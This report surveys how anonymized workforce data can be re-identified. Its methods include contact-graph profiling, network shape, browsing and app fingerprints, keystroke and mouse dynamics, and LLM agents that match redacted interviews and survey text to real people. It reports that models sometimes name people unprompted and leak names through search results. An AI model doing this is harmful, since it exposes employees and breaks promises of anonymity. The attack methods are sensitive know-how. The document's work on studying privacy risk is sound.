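| Sparse | 1.3 | 3.6 | 10.4 |
| Robust | 6.0 | 10.2 | 18.3 |

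The mathematics strictly covers only exact matching, and it is applied to the other two because it fits them well. The forecasts also become less accurate the further they extrapolate. With data on a thousandth of the people, the typical error for exact matching was 29 points, so a company of 10,000 would learn very little from a trial on ten employees. Over shorter extrapolations, the law did better than the polynomial or exponential curves that earlier researchers had fitted. *Web Scale on a Budget* (2026), which forecasts how well retrieval works in collections of up to 100 million images, treats the result as further evidence that this kind of decline is predictable.

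In the paper's example, a technique identifies 99% of people in a group of 100 and 80% in a group of 1,000. Under the law, the rate would fall to about 21% in a group of 10,000. Those rates amount to 99, 800 and about 2,100 people, so a larger group makes each guess less reliable but exposes more people in total.

Some identification techniques lose accuracy much faster than others as groups grow. Those that recognize people by whom they contact or how they write work very well in small groups but lose effectiveness quickly above 100 to 1,000 people. By contrast, for one face recognition system, the law predicts that a single photograph would identify the right person 62% of the time among everyone alive. Nobody can test that prediction, and it covers a population thousands of times larger than the million faces it is based on.

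### From the public to a workforce

Rocher and colleagues fitted their law to census and survey records and to data on browsers, phones, shopping baskets, faces and texts. None of the groups they studied was the staff of a single company, so the implications for employers are inferred rather than measured.

Many workforces number in the hundreds or low thousands, and techniques that would fail on a whole country can work well on groups that small. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) write in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* that the difficulty of a match depends on the number of candidates and the chance that the target is among them. A company file often makes matching easier on both counts. Joan's colleague, for example, knew that Joan was in the file because it covered everybody.

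Complete coverage also means that a person who is unique in the data is unique in the whole population, as Snoke (2026) points out in *How Should We Measure Empirical Risk when Synthesizing Population Data?*. In a sample, a record that looks unique might match someone who was left out, an argument Netflix used to reassure its subscribers. But sampling may offer only weak protection. In an earlier study, the three researchers behind the scaling law estimated that 15 characteristics would correctly re-identify 99.98% of Americans in any available dataset, complete or not, as Brogan reported for Imperial College London in *Anonymising personal data ‘not enough to protect privacy’, shows new study*.

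A large employer's staff aren't necessarily safer, because an observer who knows the target's department can ignore everybody else. In a company of 10,000, that might leave 100 candidates. The 99% from the paper's example shouldn't be applied to that department, because the law assumes that each record is an independent draw from the same population, and colleagues' records aren't independent. Sixty people who joined a call center on the same Monday have the same role and start date, and probably the same shifts and programs, so details that would separate sixty strangers leave them in one anonymity set. Similarly, "third floor, Tuesday, 10 a.m." is a revealing point in a city's phone records but describes nearly everyone on Joan's floor, so her 15:00 exit is much more useful for identifying her.

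Employers also create differences between employees that would not arise by chance. Suppose a company has 20 offices, each with one office manager. Office and role together identify all 20 managers. If the company had assigned them to offices at random, some offices would have had more than one manager and others none, and the expected correctness would have been about 64%. Shared routines therefore make colleagues harder to tell apart than the law assumes, while giving each office one person in each role makes them easier to tell apart. Which effect is larger depends on the company.

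For exact matching on any finished table, κ is the number of distinct combinations divided by the number of people, whether or not the records are independent. An analyst can therefore calculate it before sharing a file, and can separately count the people whose combination no one else shares. Forecasts are necessary only when someone has tested a technique on part of the workforce and wants to know how well it would work on the rest. If the test group was a single department, its members were probably more alike than the staff as a whole, and the forecast could be far off.

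### Counts from staff surveys

One such count of actual employees comes from staff surveys. Respondents are promised anonymity, but their answers often come with their sex, age group, length of service and work unit, all of which a manager is likely to know.

In 2016, the US government's annual survey of its permanent full-time employees went to about 900,000 people at more than 80 agencies, and just under half replied. Lewis and Krenzke (2017), in *Can a Synthetic Data Approach Applied to High Risk Data Result in*, matched the original responses against themselves within each work unit, using 15 details that might indirectly identify someone. If three records were identical, they counted each as having a one-in-three chance of a correct match. On average, the match was right 88% of the time, with a range of 57% to 98% across work units.

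That figure is high for a real workforce, but it assumes an observer who knows all 15 details correctly and knows that the target replied. Lewis and Krenzke note that they did not adjust for the half who did not reply, which would lower the risk. For example, a woman may be the only supervisor of her age among the respondents, but another supervisor who matches her may not have replied.

They did allow for missing people when they assessed the file that the government releases to the public, by estimating how many respondents who were unique in the file on 12 details were also unique in their whole work unit. The resulting risk averaged 28% and ranged from 3% to 69%, which they called high. The government had already tried to protect the file by naming a work unit only if it had at least 250 respondents, merging some categories and deleting details from the records most at risk. A minimum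 group size of 250 gives limited protection when each person has a separate row with a dozen details.

Lewis and Krenzke describe a trade-off between two kinds of detail. The government could publish exact work units without demographics, or full demographics without work units, and either would carry less risk than publishing both. The 200-person firm would face the same choice between naming the department and giving the role and start year.

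In October 2016, the Australian Public Service Commission withdrew a published file of 96,000 public servants' responses to its staff survey, according to iTnews' *Govt pulls dataset that jeopardised 96,000 employees*. The file left out names but included, for the first time, a code for each person's agency. Although the codes did not name the agencies, the Commission was concerned that they would make it relatively easy to work out who had written a response. The codes split each large group of similar respondents into smaller groups, one for each agency represented. People had downloaded the file 58 times before it was withdrawn. The Commission said it had never published information identifying individuals, and the article mentions no case in which anyone was identified.

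The Australian Public Service Commission still publishes individual responses to its employee census, but includes answers to only a limited number of demographic questions (*2025 APS Employee Census*, 2025). This limit matters more now because 81% of eligible staff responded in 2025, so an observer can be fairly confident that any given colleague is in the data.

These surveys measure how identifiable employees are from facts such as age and rank, not from records of their daily activity. Researchers do not appear to have published a comparable count for a company's badge logs or calendars. Such records contain many more details than a survey form, which should make people easier to single out, but people who attend the same meeting share many of those details.

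## Identification from contacts, app use, typing and mouse movement

In a matching attack, such as the one on the Netflix ratings, an observer needs facts from the period the file covers. In what researchers call a profiling attack, the observer relies on a person's habits and can use data from another period. If Joan writes to much the same people at much the same hours every week, a week of her email from April may be enough to pick out her record in a coded file from January, even though no message appears in both.

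### Recognizing people by their contacts

Creţu, Monti and colleagues (2022), in *Interaction data are identifiable even across long periods of time*, tested a profiling attack on 35 weeks of call and text records from 43,606 subscribers of a mobile carrier, with codes in place of names. Each record listed the two parties, the time, who started the exchange, whether it was a call or a text, and the length of any call. An email log holds much the same information, apart from call length.

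The observer must already have both the coded file that includes the target and, from another period, at least a week of the target's interactions under their real name. Suppose Joan's company deletes the names from its mail logs after three months and keeps the coded version for planning. An administrator could use this week's named log to look for Joan in last winter's coded archive. Someone who could see only Joan's mailbox could try the same search using her messages.

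The observer first splits the file into weeks and draws a contact graph for each person and week, with a dot for the person, a dot for everyone they called or texted, and lines for the interactions. The graph can include only direct contacts or also their own contacts. In the test, a contact had a different code in each person's graph, so the observer couldn't look for a familiar code.

Next, a program turns each week of interactions into statistics, known as features. They include the number of people someone contacted, the share of contacts who account for 80% of the interactions, and the usual time between interactions. The observer can calculate these for the target from a graph of direct contacts alone, but needs a graph that goes one step further, and so includes the contacts' other calls, to calculate them for the contacts too.

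A graph attention network, a neural network for data about connections, then combines the features. It gives each contact a weight, takes the weighted average of the contacts' features, and joins the result to the target's own features. The weights are learned in training, so contacts whose behavior helps to tell people apart count for more. The output is a list of numbers, called an embedding, that serves as the target's profile for the week.

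Training also brings profiles of the same person closer together and moves those of different people apart. It uses three profiles at a time: h from one week of a person's data, h⁺ from another week of the same person's data, and h⁻ from somebody else. The network adjusts to reduce the triplet loss:

max(0, ‖h − h⁺‖ − ‖h − h⁻‖ + λ)

Here ‖h − h⁺‖ is the distance between the first two profiles, and λ is the margin by which the other person's profile should be further away. Suppose two of Joan's weeks are 0.4 apart and λ is 0.2. Another employee's profile at a distance of 0.9 gives a loss of zero, so the network doesn't change. A profile at 0.5 gives a loss of 0.1, and training adjusts the network to separate the two people. Training needs codes that show which weeks belong to the same person, but it doesn't need names.

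Finally, the observer computes Joan's profile from the named week and finds the nearest profile in the coded file. If that profile is hers, the observer can read all her interactions in the file.

Using only direct contacts, the attack identified 14.7% of subscribers when the named week came immediately after the coded one. Adding the contacts' contacts raised this to 52.4%, and the right person was among the ten nearest profiles 77.2% of the time. A random guess would be right once in 43,606 tries. Most of the success therefore came from how people's contacts behaved, which the people themselves can't control. Including contacts one step further out added only about four percentage points. A 2014 method, which the researchers rebuilt and ran on the same data, identified 0.3% of subscribers.

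A shortlist of ten candidates can be nearly as useful as a correct first guess. An observer who knows that Joan works in Leeds and starts before eight could probably rule out the other nine.

The success rate fell slowly as the gap between the two periods grew. After 20 weeks, the attack identified 24.3% of people from their contacts and their contacts' contacts, but only 5.8% from direct contacts alone. It did worse in weeks with a national holiday, when people's routines change. Making a guess from each of 16 weeks of named data and choosing the most frequent one raised the success rate from 52.4% to 66.0%.

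Some people were much easier to identify than others. People who had many interactions, or who spread them evenly across their contacts, were more identifiable, while the length of their calls made no difference. In an office, a busy project coordinator might therefore be easier to identify than an engineer who writes three emails a day.

Creţu and colleagues also tried the attack on Bluetooth records of which phones had been near each other, collected from 587 university students over four weeks. Using only direct contacts, the attack identified 26.4% of the students and ranked the right student among the top ten 60.1% of the time. The phone call test had about 74 times as many candidates, so these results don't show that meetings reveal more than phone calls.

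Neither population was a workforce, so the attack could work better or worse on employees. Most companies are closer in size to the student group than to the phone carrier, which makes identification easier. A company-wide log would also usually give each contact the same code in everybody's records, providing information that was unavailable in the phone test. But colleagues' shared routines may make their profiles harder to tell apart, and a reorganization can suddenly change an employee's contacts. Researchers do not appear to have published a test of this attack on a company's mail or chat logs, so the 52.4% figure is evidence that the method works but can't be used to estimate its success rate in any office.

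### Identification from the shape of a network

An observer may be able to identify an employee from her contacts and the links among them, without times or message counts. Researchers call this pattern a neighborhood. Suppose the observer knows that Joan has four contacts and that only two of them write to each other. If nobody else in a coded network has exactly four contacts with exactly one link among them, that record must be hers.

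A person's chance of having a unique neighborhood depends heavily on how many contacts they have. Four contacts can be linked to one another in 11 structurally different ways, and ten contacts in about 12 million. Romanini, Lehmann and Kivelä (2020), in *Privacy and Uniqueness of Neighborhoods in Social Networks*, measured uniqueness in simulated networks and in 30 real ones. In the simulations, almost nobody was unique when the average number of contacts was low, and almost everyone was when it was high, with only a narrow range in between. Their rule of thumb is that the risk is high when people have more than ten contacts on average.

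Four of the real networks consist of email, and they provide some of the few figures from actual organizations:

| Email network | People or addresses | Average contacts | Share with a unique neighborhood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing company | 167 | 38.9 | 76.6% |
| Spanish university | 1,133 | 9.6 | 49.2% |
| Democratic National Committee, which runs the US Democratic Party | 906 | 23.0 | 28.3% |
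| Enron, a US energy company | 87,273 | 6.9 | 9.0% |

The Enron figure may understate how easily the company's staff could be identified. The published emails came from a few mailboxes, so most of the addresses belong to people who appear only because they exchanged messages with the owner of one of those mailboxes. Romanini and colleagues point out that this kind of sampling leaves many people with very few links, and people with few links are rarely unique.

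The Democratic National Committee's network is also unusual in that a link means two people received the same email. People who received only one email, and the same one, therefore have identical neighborhoods, which may explain why so few people were unique despite having 23 contacts on average.

These figures count unique people, not successful attacks. To identify someone from a unique neighborhood, an observer must know all of that person's contacts and every link among them in the period the file covers. Few employees could list 39 of a colleague's contacts correctly, and one mistake can prevent an exact match. If six teammates are all in touch with one another and with nobody outside the team, their neighborhoods are identical, so none of them is unique.

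More distant links can distinguish people whose direct connections look alike. De Jong, van der Loo and Takes (2023), in *The effect of distant connections on node anonymity in complex networks*, found that knowing the links up to two steps away, instead of one, raised the share of unique people by an average of 24 percentage points, while going from two steps to five added only four more. Creţu and colleagues found a similar pattern in phone calls, where data on contacts' contacts helped greatly to identify people and data from one step further helped very little.

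An observer may not know everything about a colleague's contacts, so de Jong and colleagues tested a weaker assumption. The observer knows the target's neighborhood and that the target is in touch with a particular person whose own neighborhood is unique. Knowing about this link at least doubled the share of identifiable people in 19 of 36 networks. For example, a chief executive's pattern of contacts may be easy to recognize. If the observer knows that Joan writes to the chief executive, they can rule out everyone who doesn't.

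No measure of network shape can distinguish two people who have exactly the same contacts. About 7% of the people in the manufacturing company's network matched someone else in this way. But if Joan were one of them, an observer who narrowed the search to two matching records would still learn whom she writes to, because both list the same contacts.

### Browsing, apps and other routines

The websites people visit most can also distinguish them. *Browsing behavior exposes identities on the Web* (Oliveira, Yang and colleagues, 2025) studied 2,148 members of a German online panel during October 2018. The researchers listed each person's most visited domains, counting all pages on bbc.com, for example, as one domain. A list of the top four was unique for 95% of the panel. When the researchers counted only the panel's 100 most popular domains, a list of the top five was still unique for 82%.

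To test whether the fingerprints lasted, the researchers took ten hours of each person's browsing and compared the first five with the last five. They re-identified 60% of people with lists of five domains, 80% with ten and 90% with fifteen. The increase suggests that the lists didn't have to match exactly, because two ordered lists of fifteen are less likely to be identical than two lists of five. The halves were consecutive, and the researchers make no claim about longer periods, so the 90% figure doesn't show that someone could recognize an employee's browsing a month later.

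Identifying employees would probably take longer lists of domains than identifying members of the panel did. More than 80% of the panel shared their most visited domain with someone else, and a company's staff are likely to have several in common, such as the intranet, webmail and the HR portal. Sites that few people visit distinguish people much better. The website of her son's school might distinguish Joan from all 999 colleagues, although she may visit it too rarely for it to appear in every week's log.

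*Temporal Limits of Privacy in Human Behavior* (Sekara, Mones and Jonsson, 2018) found the same contrast between popular and unpopular choices in a year of phone app records from 3.5 million people. Knowing four apps chosen at random from those a person had used was enough to single out 21.8% of people, but knowing their four least popular apps singled out 91.2%. People's apps changed at a roughly constant rate from month to month, so an old list gradually becomes less useful for identifying someone.

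The users in that study had 1.1 million apps among them. A company that issues standard laptops offers its staff far less variety, so most employees' app logs should look more alike, except those of people with specialist software, such as Joan's payroll program.

Sekara and colleagues measured uniqueness within one dataset. Later researchers turned to profiling, as Creţu and colleagues had done for contacts. In *AI-based Re-identification of Behavioral Clickstream Data*, Vamosi, Platzer and Reutterer (2022) adapted techniques from face recognition to clickstreams, records of the pages someone clicks through. They showed that a general resemblance between two records could identify a person even when the records shared no data points.

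Tournier and de Montjoye (2022), in *Expanding the attack surface*, tested this kind of attack on two other routines. They used phone locations from one period to correctly identify 79% of the people in a file of half a million from an earlier period. They also identified 65% of 85,000 online shoppers from their grocery orders. The success rate for location fell by 0.93 percentage points with each extra week between the two periods.

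The method also reliably estimated the probability that each match was correct. Of the location matches with an estimated probability above 95%, only about 5% were wrong. An observer could therefore act on the high-probability matches and discard the rest.

Badge and Wi-Fi logs also record movement, but within a few floors instead of across a country. The people who were easiest to identify from their phones had visited more places (a median of 30, against 21 for the others) and lived in less densely populated areas. An office building has much less of this variety, so the 79% is weak evidence of how recognizable someone's movements inside it would be.

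### What typing and mouse movement record

A keyboard can register when each key goes down and when it comes up. *Transfer Learning of Keystroke Dynamics for Cross-Device User Authentication* (Kaluarachchi, Kandanaarachchi and colleagues, 2026) defines the usual measurements. Hold time is how long a key stays down. Flight time is the interval between events on two successive keys, such as releasing H and pressing E. It can be negative, since a fast typist may press E before releasing H.

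A mouse log records the cursor's position over time, so a program can calculate the cursor's path, speed and direction. In *Temporal Image Representations for Mouse Dynamics Authentication*, Li, Devlen and Hou (2026) converted sequences of 125 mouse events into images and trained image recognition models to tell users apart. Adding speed to the images generally improved the results, because two people can trace similar paths at different speeds.

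These methods can work without the typed text. They matter most when a monitoring product records the timing of keystrokes but not which keys were pressed, because a log of the typed text may well contain the employee's name.

### Verifying a claim and searching a crowd

Most researchers in this field want to improve security, so they test verification, in which software checks whether someone logged in as Joan types like her stored profile. The software calculates a similarity score and accepts anyone above a threshold. A higher threshold wrongly accepts fewer other people but wrongly rejects Joan more often. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where these two mistakes are equally frequent. If it is 5%, the software rejects 5% of Joan's attempts and accepts 5% of other people's. A coin toss would have an equal error rate of 50%.

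Searching for one person among thousands is much harder. Suppose an observer compares an unnamed typing sample with the profiles of all 1,000 employees. At an equal error rate of 5%, the sample has a 95% chance of matching the person who typed it, but it will also match about 50 of the other 999. The observer could choose the closest match instead, but can't tell from the equal error rate how often that match would be right. The typing and mouse results below are all for verification.

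Error rates are very low under favorable conditions. In *Impact of Data Breadth and Depth on Performance of Siamese Neural Network*, Wahab, Hou and colleagues (2025) achieved 0.7% on a dataset in which 51 people typed the same password 400 times each. They also describe TypeNet, a 2021 neural network that other researchers trained on 68,000 typists. Its equal error rate was 1.2% for 1,000 new people from the same dataset, but 26.8% on a different dataset of people typing freely. Employees writing emails are more like those free typists than like people repeating a password for an experiment.

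### How accuracy changes over weeks and across devices

Typing habits also change over time. In *Template Ageing and Longitudinal Verification in Fixed-Text Keystroke Dynamics*, Parkinson, Khan and colleagues (2026) had 85 people type 40 passwords four times each in weekly sessions over eight weeks. They compared four methods, from a simple measure of distance to a recent type of neural network. When the stored profile and the new sample came from the same week, the equal error rates ranged from 14.6% to 27.2%. With seven weeks between them, the range was 25.5% to 37.1%. The same method was the most accurate at every gap, but it too was less accurate after seven weeks.

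In their results, the best method failed to recognize the right person 93.9% of the time when the threshold was strict enough to accept only 0.1% of other people. An observer using it to search 1,000 employees would get about one false match per search and find the right person in about one search out of 16.

However, a password of 6 to 12 characters is a very short sample, and an employee may press thousands of keys in a day. Combining many samples should make correct identification more likely. Li and colleagues averaged the scores from several stretches of mouse movement because they considered decisions based on a single stretch impractical.

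People's typing rhythms can change between devices, which makes them harder to identify. Kaluarachchi and colleagues had only a little tablet typing from each of 114 people, so they used typing from each person's phone to help verify their identity on the tablet. A neural network learned how a person's timings changed between the two devices and converted the phone data to resemble tablet typing. The equal error rate was 14.2%, compared with 24.7% and 35.0% for two earlier methods. Both devices have touchscreens, so it is unclear how well the technique would work for an employee who switches from an office keyboard to a laptop at home.

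Of the four datasets Li and colleagues used, Balabit comes closest to office monitoring. It covers ten people doing their everyday work tasks remotely. The best equal error rate was 5.21% when the other nine people's ordinary sessions served as impostor sessions, but 12.70% when the test used sessions labeled as an impostor using the target's account.

The other three datasets had between 21 and 28 people. The models trained on the first two-thirds of each session and were tested on the rest, so they had no time to become outdated. The lowest error rate was 0.59% for people using their own computers and 6.16% for people who all used the same mouse and monitor. The models may therefore have recognized some of the equipment as well as the person. This would be a weakness in a security check, but an observer could still identify an employee by recognizing her laptop.

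Typing and mouse data are probably most useful to an observer who has already narrowed the candidates. If other records point to the four payroll employees in Leeds, Joan could be confused with only three other people. At an equal error rate of 5%, a sample of her typing would falsely match an average of 0.15 of them, compared with 50 people across the company.

### Results by type of data

In the table, "identified" means the method picked the right person from the gallery, and "unique" means nobody else in the data had the same pattern. The equal error rate (EER) measures accuracy in checking one claimed identity, and a lower rate is better. The shares of unique people can't be compared directly with the identification rates, because they are based on the assumption that the observer's facts are correct and come from the same data.

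| Data | Population | Gallery | Result | Time gap | At work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls and texts, direct contacts | Mobile subscribers | 43,606 | 14.7% identified | 1 week | No |
| Calls and texts, with contacts' contacts | Mobile subscribers | 43,606 | 52.4% identified; 24.3% at the longer gap | 1 week; 20 weeks | No |
| Bluetooth proximity | University students | 587 | 26.4% identified | 1 week | No |
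| Email network shape | Manufacturing company | 167 | 76.6% unique | None | Yes |
| Email network shape | Spanish university | 1,133 | 49.2% unique | None | At least partly |
| Most visited domains | German online panel | 2,148 | 60%, 80% and 90% re-identified with 5, 10 and 15 domains | None; consecutive five-hour halves | No |
| Four least popular apps | Phone users | 3.5 million | 91.2% unique | None | No |
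| Phone location | Phone users | 500,000 | 79% identified | Consecutive periods | No |
| Grocery orders | Online shoppers | 85,000 | 65% identified | Separate periods | No |
| Typing, fixed passwords | 85 volunteers | One claimed identity | Best EER 14.6%; 25.5% at the longer gap | Same week; 7 weeks | No |
| Typing, phone to tablet | 114 volunteers | One claimed identity | EER 14.2% | Not stated | No |
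| Mouse movement | 10 remote workers | One claimed identity | EER 5.21% or 12.70%, depending on the impostors | Separate sessions | Yes |

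## Identification from anonymized text by language models

The attacks on contacts, browsing and typing use structured records, with fixed fields such as a time and a recipient. Employees also produce a lot of free text, including survey comments, support tickets, chat messages and interview transcripts. Companies that want to share this text often delete the names and treat the rest as anonymous. Language models have greatly reduced the work of identifying writers from the text that remains. An investigator could always have identified some of them, but few people would spend hours on each of a thousand survey comments.

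### Why text identifies people without names

Suppose Joan Birtles's employer runs an anonymous survey and one of the comments reads: "Since we changed payroll systems in March I've covered month-end alone while training our newest starter, and nobody asked us before moving the cut-off." The comment contains several quasi-identifiers, even though it names nobody. "Cut-off" and "month-end" are payroll jargon, the change of system is a dated project, and the mention of a new starter reveals who recently joined the team. Each of these details fits several employees, but Joan is probably the only one who fits them all.

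An analyst can list the columns in a table that might identify someone and count the combinations. Doing this for text is much harder because any phrase could identify the writer. Masking software usually looks for set categories such as names, places and email addresses. Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, point out that ordinary phrasing, such as a description of a role together with a project and a time span, can also identify people. Masking software would find almost nothing to remove from Joan's comment except the word "March".

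### The Anthropic Interviewer case

On December 4, 2025, the AI company Anthropic released transcripts of 1,250 interviews with professionals about how they used AI at work. Anthropic conducted the interviews to test Anthropic Interviewer, a tool in which Claude asks questions and follows up on the answers for 10 to 15 minutes (Anthropic, 2025). The participants were 1,000 people from a range of occupations, 125 creative professionals and 125 scientists. Anthropic recruited them through crowdworking platforms, but all of them had another main job. The company removed some identifying details before publishing the transcripts.

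*Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (Li, 2026) describes how Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, used language models to match anonymized interviews to publications. She had her first matches within a day. Li focused on the interviews with scientists, whom Claude had asked to describe a recent project from the initial idea to the final output. One model picked out the 24 interviews that discussed published work. Another searched the web for publications matching each interview and rated its confidence in each candidate. It gave very high confidence ratings to matches for seven interviews. Li checked these by hand, comparing details such as methods, timelines and the make-up of the team, and accepted six. The seventh scientist's project was probably still under review.

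Li linked six of the 24 interviews (25%) to specific publications, or just under 5% of all 125 interviews. A paper with five authors leaves five candidates for the interviewee, but some of the six publications were theses or dissertations, which have only one author. Each attempt cost less than $0.50 and took about four minutes. Li had similar success when she typed requests into consumer AI services with web search.

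Several participants in Anthropic's interviews revealed little in any single answer, but follow-up questions drew out more details until the project was recognizable. People "may not fully realize what they have shared", Li said in Northeastern University's *Anthropic’s ‘anonymous’ interviews cracked by professor with an LLM* (2026). An employer that replaces its survey form with a chatbot could see the same effect.

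Li lists several ways identification could harm the participants. Some had criticized their colleagues' research practices or use of AI, and being identified could damage those relationships. Others had admitted to a lack of confidence in their technical skills, or described uses of AI that might break the rules of their institution or a journal. People often hide their use of AI at work, so exposure could be distressing in itself. The number of people at risk may grow, because a project that matched nothing in December becomes searchable when a paper about it is published.

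Anthropic replied that participants had consented to the public release of their raw transcripts, and that it had advised them not to share identifying information if they wanted to stay anonymous. It called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". But the interviewer had assured people in the general workforce group that what they shared "won't be personally attributed to you". Li argues that participants could reasonably have thought the release would be anonymized.

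Li had asked Anthropic to take the dataset down, at least temporarily, and to seek consent again. As of January 8, 2026, Anthropic had only clarified how the dataset's page described the consent. For interviews since March 23, 2026, it tells participants that it may publish or share their de-identified responses, consistent with choices they make during the session. Anthropic's main defense was that participants had consented, which an employer couldn't claim if it had promised its staff an anonymous survey.

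### The four stages of a match

Lermen and colleagues divide this kind of identification into four stages: extract, search, reason and calibrate. In their main test, they removed names, links and other direct identifiers from accounts on Hacker News, a technology forum. They then used the LinkedIn profiles of 987 people to look for the same people's accounts among about 89,000 forum users.

In the extraction step, a language model summarizes what a person's posts reveal about them, such as their work and interests. In the search step, a program converts each summary into an embedding that represents its meaning and finds the 100 forum users whose summaries are closest to the LinkedIn profile. In the reasoning step, one language model picks the most likely match from the 100, or none, and a stronger model compares that person with the profile in more detail. In the calibration step, the observer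 discards matches for which the stronger model's confidence is below a threshold.

Joan's employer could use the same stages to match survey comments to staff, with signed emails in place of LinkedIn profiles. The search might narrow down who wrote the payroll comment to ten people in payroll and finance. A model would then have to identify the only one of them who was training somebody.

The method found 45.1% of the 987 people when the threshold was set so that 99% of matches were right. A version of the Netflix attack adapted to compare skills, employers, schools and cities found 0.1%. The search stage alone found 4.4%, so most of the improvement came from having a model reason about the candidates. The paper's separate analysis of group size gives 33.0% for the same number of candidates and the same precision, so the 45.1% is not exact.

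Lermen and colleagues also tested an AI agent that had to search the web rather than choose from a list of candidates. They gave it summaries of 338 Hacker News users, again without direct identifiers. It correctly named 226, or 67%, and gave 25 wrong names, a precision of 90%. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. They then tried it on 33 of the scientists Anthropic had interviewed. It proposed names for 11, and the researchers judged nine of these to be right, a precision of 82%. In the other two cases, the transcript contradicted something in the named person's academic profile.

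People who wrote in general terms were harder to identify. The agent identified only nine of 36 Reddit users who had asked for career advice, because many of them discussed software engineering without mentioning an employer, project or qualification that set them apart. People were easier to identify when they had repeated more details across forums. When the researchers matched people's posts in a large film forum with their posts in smaller ones, they found, at 90% precision, 3.1% of those who had mentioned one film in both places and 48.1% of those who had mentioned at least ten. This method therefore poses little danger to an employee who writes "communication could be better", but more to one who describes three projects.

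### More candidates, or no right answer

Lermen and colleagues repeated the LinkedIn test with different numbers of Hacker News users. The table shows the share of people they found at 90% precision.

| Candidates | All four stages | Search without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90.0% | 80.0% |
| 100 | 82.0% | 74.0% |
| 1,000 | 68.3% | 47.6% |
| 10,000 | 63.2% | 40.3% |
| 89,000 | 55.2% | 26.6% |

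The share of people the full method identified fell by only 13 percentage points as the number of candidates grew from 1,000 to 89,000. If the trend continued, the method would still identify about 45% of people among a million candidates. A large workforce's size alone therefore offers little protection against this method.

In these tests, every person had a matching account to find. A real observer may be looking for somebody who isn't there, and any name the method then produces is wrong. Let π be the share of people who have a match. Of those people, the method matches a share T correctly and a share M to the wrong record. It also assigns a record to a share F of the people who have no match. Its precision is

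πT / (πT + πM + (1 − π)F)

Suppose a manager uses a language model to look for each of 1,000 employees' comments in an anonymized survey. The model finds the right comment for 50% of the employees who wrote one and a wrong comment for 5%. It also assigns somebody else's comment to 10% of those who wrote nothing. If everyone commented, the model would make 500 correct matches and 50 wrong ones, so 91% of its matches would be correct. If only 100 people commented, it would make 50 correct matches and 95 wrong ones, so only 34% would be correct.

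The manager could restore the precision by raising the threshold, but would then find fewer people. Lermen and colleagues tested this by matching Reddit users' comments with comments the same people had written at least a year later. The version of their method they used for this test found 47.8% of people at 90% precision when everyone had a match. They calculate that if only one person in 10,000 had a match, it would still find about 9% of those people at that precision.

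The data don't support that last figure. To be right 90% of the time when matches are so rare, the method could wrongly assign a record to only about one in a million of the people who have none. The test included 5,000 such people, far too few to measure an error rate that low. The test does show that the method can stay reliable when a moderate share of the targets are missing.

Lermen and colleagues also acknowledge that their results may overstate how many people an attack would find in practice. The Hacker News users had publicly linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles, so they may have cared little about anonymity and revealed more than most. The Reddit test avoided this problem but compared two halves of one account, which are probably more alike than two separate accounts would be. The researchers also could not fully verify the matches for the scientists.

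They argue that the rate of wrong guesses should still carry over to real attacks, because a cautious method should not make more mistakes about an average internet user. This is less convincing for a workforce. People on the same team share an employer and often a project and a deadline, unlike most strangers on a forum, so a model could confidently identify the wrong person.

### Later tests on interviews and chat logs

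Two later studies extended the search to all 1,250 Anthropic interviews. Li, Wen and Li (2026), in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, judged 53 of them re-identifiable. After they masked names and similar details in those 53 with Microsoft's Presidio tool, language models could still identify 26 to 40, depending on the model. Wen and Li used a stricter rule, counting a match only if a model named the same person in at least three of four attempts, and found 43 matches, or 3.4%. Scientists were easier to identify than the other groups. These totals are better guides to the risk for a typical interviewee than Li's 25%, which covers only scientists who had discussed published work. However, neither team could confirm its matches with the participants.

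Wen and Li created 822 artificial interviews about using AI at work, each based on a real person whose identity they knew. The interviews drew on public facts about people who had introduced themselves on r/IAmA, a Reddit forum where people answer questions about their lives. A language model wrote the interviews, and reviewers removed names and other direct identifiers. The five most accurate of the 15 setups Wen and Li tested each identified between 47% and 48% of the people.

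As with the phone location attack, an observer could tell which matches to trust, because six setups were right 89% to 97% of the time when they reported high confidence. Web search helped, but three models identified 15% to 28% of people without it, using what they had learned in training. Blocking an assistant's internet access would therefore not fully protect publicly known employees.

The people in this test were unusually visible. More than half were journalists, filmmakers, company heads, professors or actors, and Wen and Li warn against treating the results as an estimate for the population. Even within this group, results varied widely by occupation. Counting only confident matches, the setups identified 51% of professors on average but 6% of actors. Professors' publications and affiliations are easy to search and belong to few people, while an actor shares each credit with a large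 cast.

A stranger searching the web would probably find Joan much harder to identify than the scientists, because her work in payroll leaves few public traces. But inside the company, project pages, tickets and old emails could help identify her, as publications helped identify the scientists. Li expects the risk to grow as models gain access to internal databases.

*From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong et al., 2026) reports one of the few tests on a group's internal text. The researchers took ChatGPT logs from their own group, which had at most 12 possible users, and masked names, email addresses and file paths. They gave 30 of the conversations to an AI agent with web search, which correctly named one member by combining details such as affiliation, research topic and the timing of events. The group could check the answer because it knew its own members, but a single success doesn't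 show how often such an attempt would work. Researchers also tend to have careers that can be searched online, which may make them easier to identify than other employees.

The same study found that models sometimes identify people without being asked to. Ko and colleagues gave models pairs of tables, one with identities and one without, in which exactly one person appeared in both. They asked an ordinary question, such as whether customers who write reviews spend more. Claude 4.5 pointed out the shared person in 70% to 80% of cases, depending on the type of clue, and GPT-5 in 0% to 25%. One type of clue included the time people started work and their visits to restricted areas, which a badge log would also show. Each table had only ten rows, so these rates don't apply to a company's files. But they suggest that an HR analyst who asks an assistant to compare anonymous survey responses with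 absence records could receive a name without asking for one.

Telling models to protect privacy cut these unrequested identifications to 7% or less for every model, although the models also did somewhat worse at the task. A model given such an instruction may still run the search and only withhold the name. When Wen and Li told models not to identify people, the models often withheld the name, but in 37% of those cases the name had already appeared in their search results. Anyone who can read an assistant's search history could find it there.

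### Writing style

All these methods depend mainly on what people write about, whereas stylometry identifies authors by how they write, using features such as sentence structure and the frequency of words like "of" and "but". It could identify an employee whose comment contains no revealing facts. It requires writing samples from known authors, and employers have plenty. *Per-sender neural network classifiers for email authorship validation* (2025) uses emails by Enron staff to check whether a message comes from its supposed sender. It covers two employees, one with more than 3,000 emails and the other with 369.

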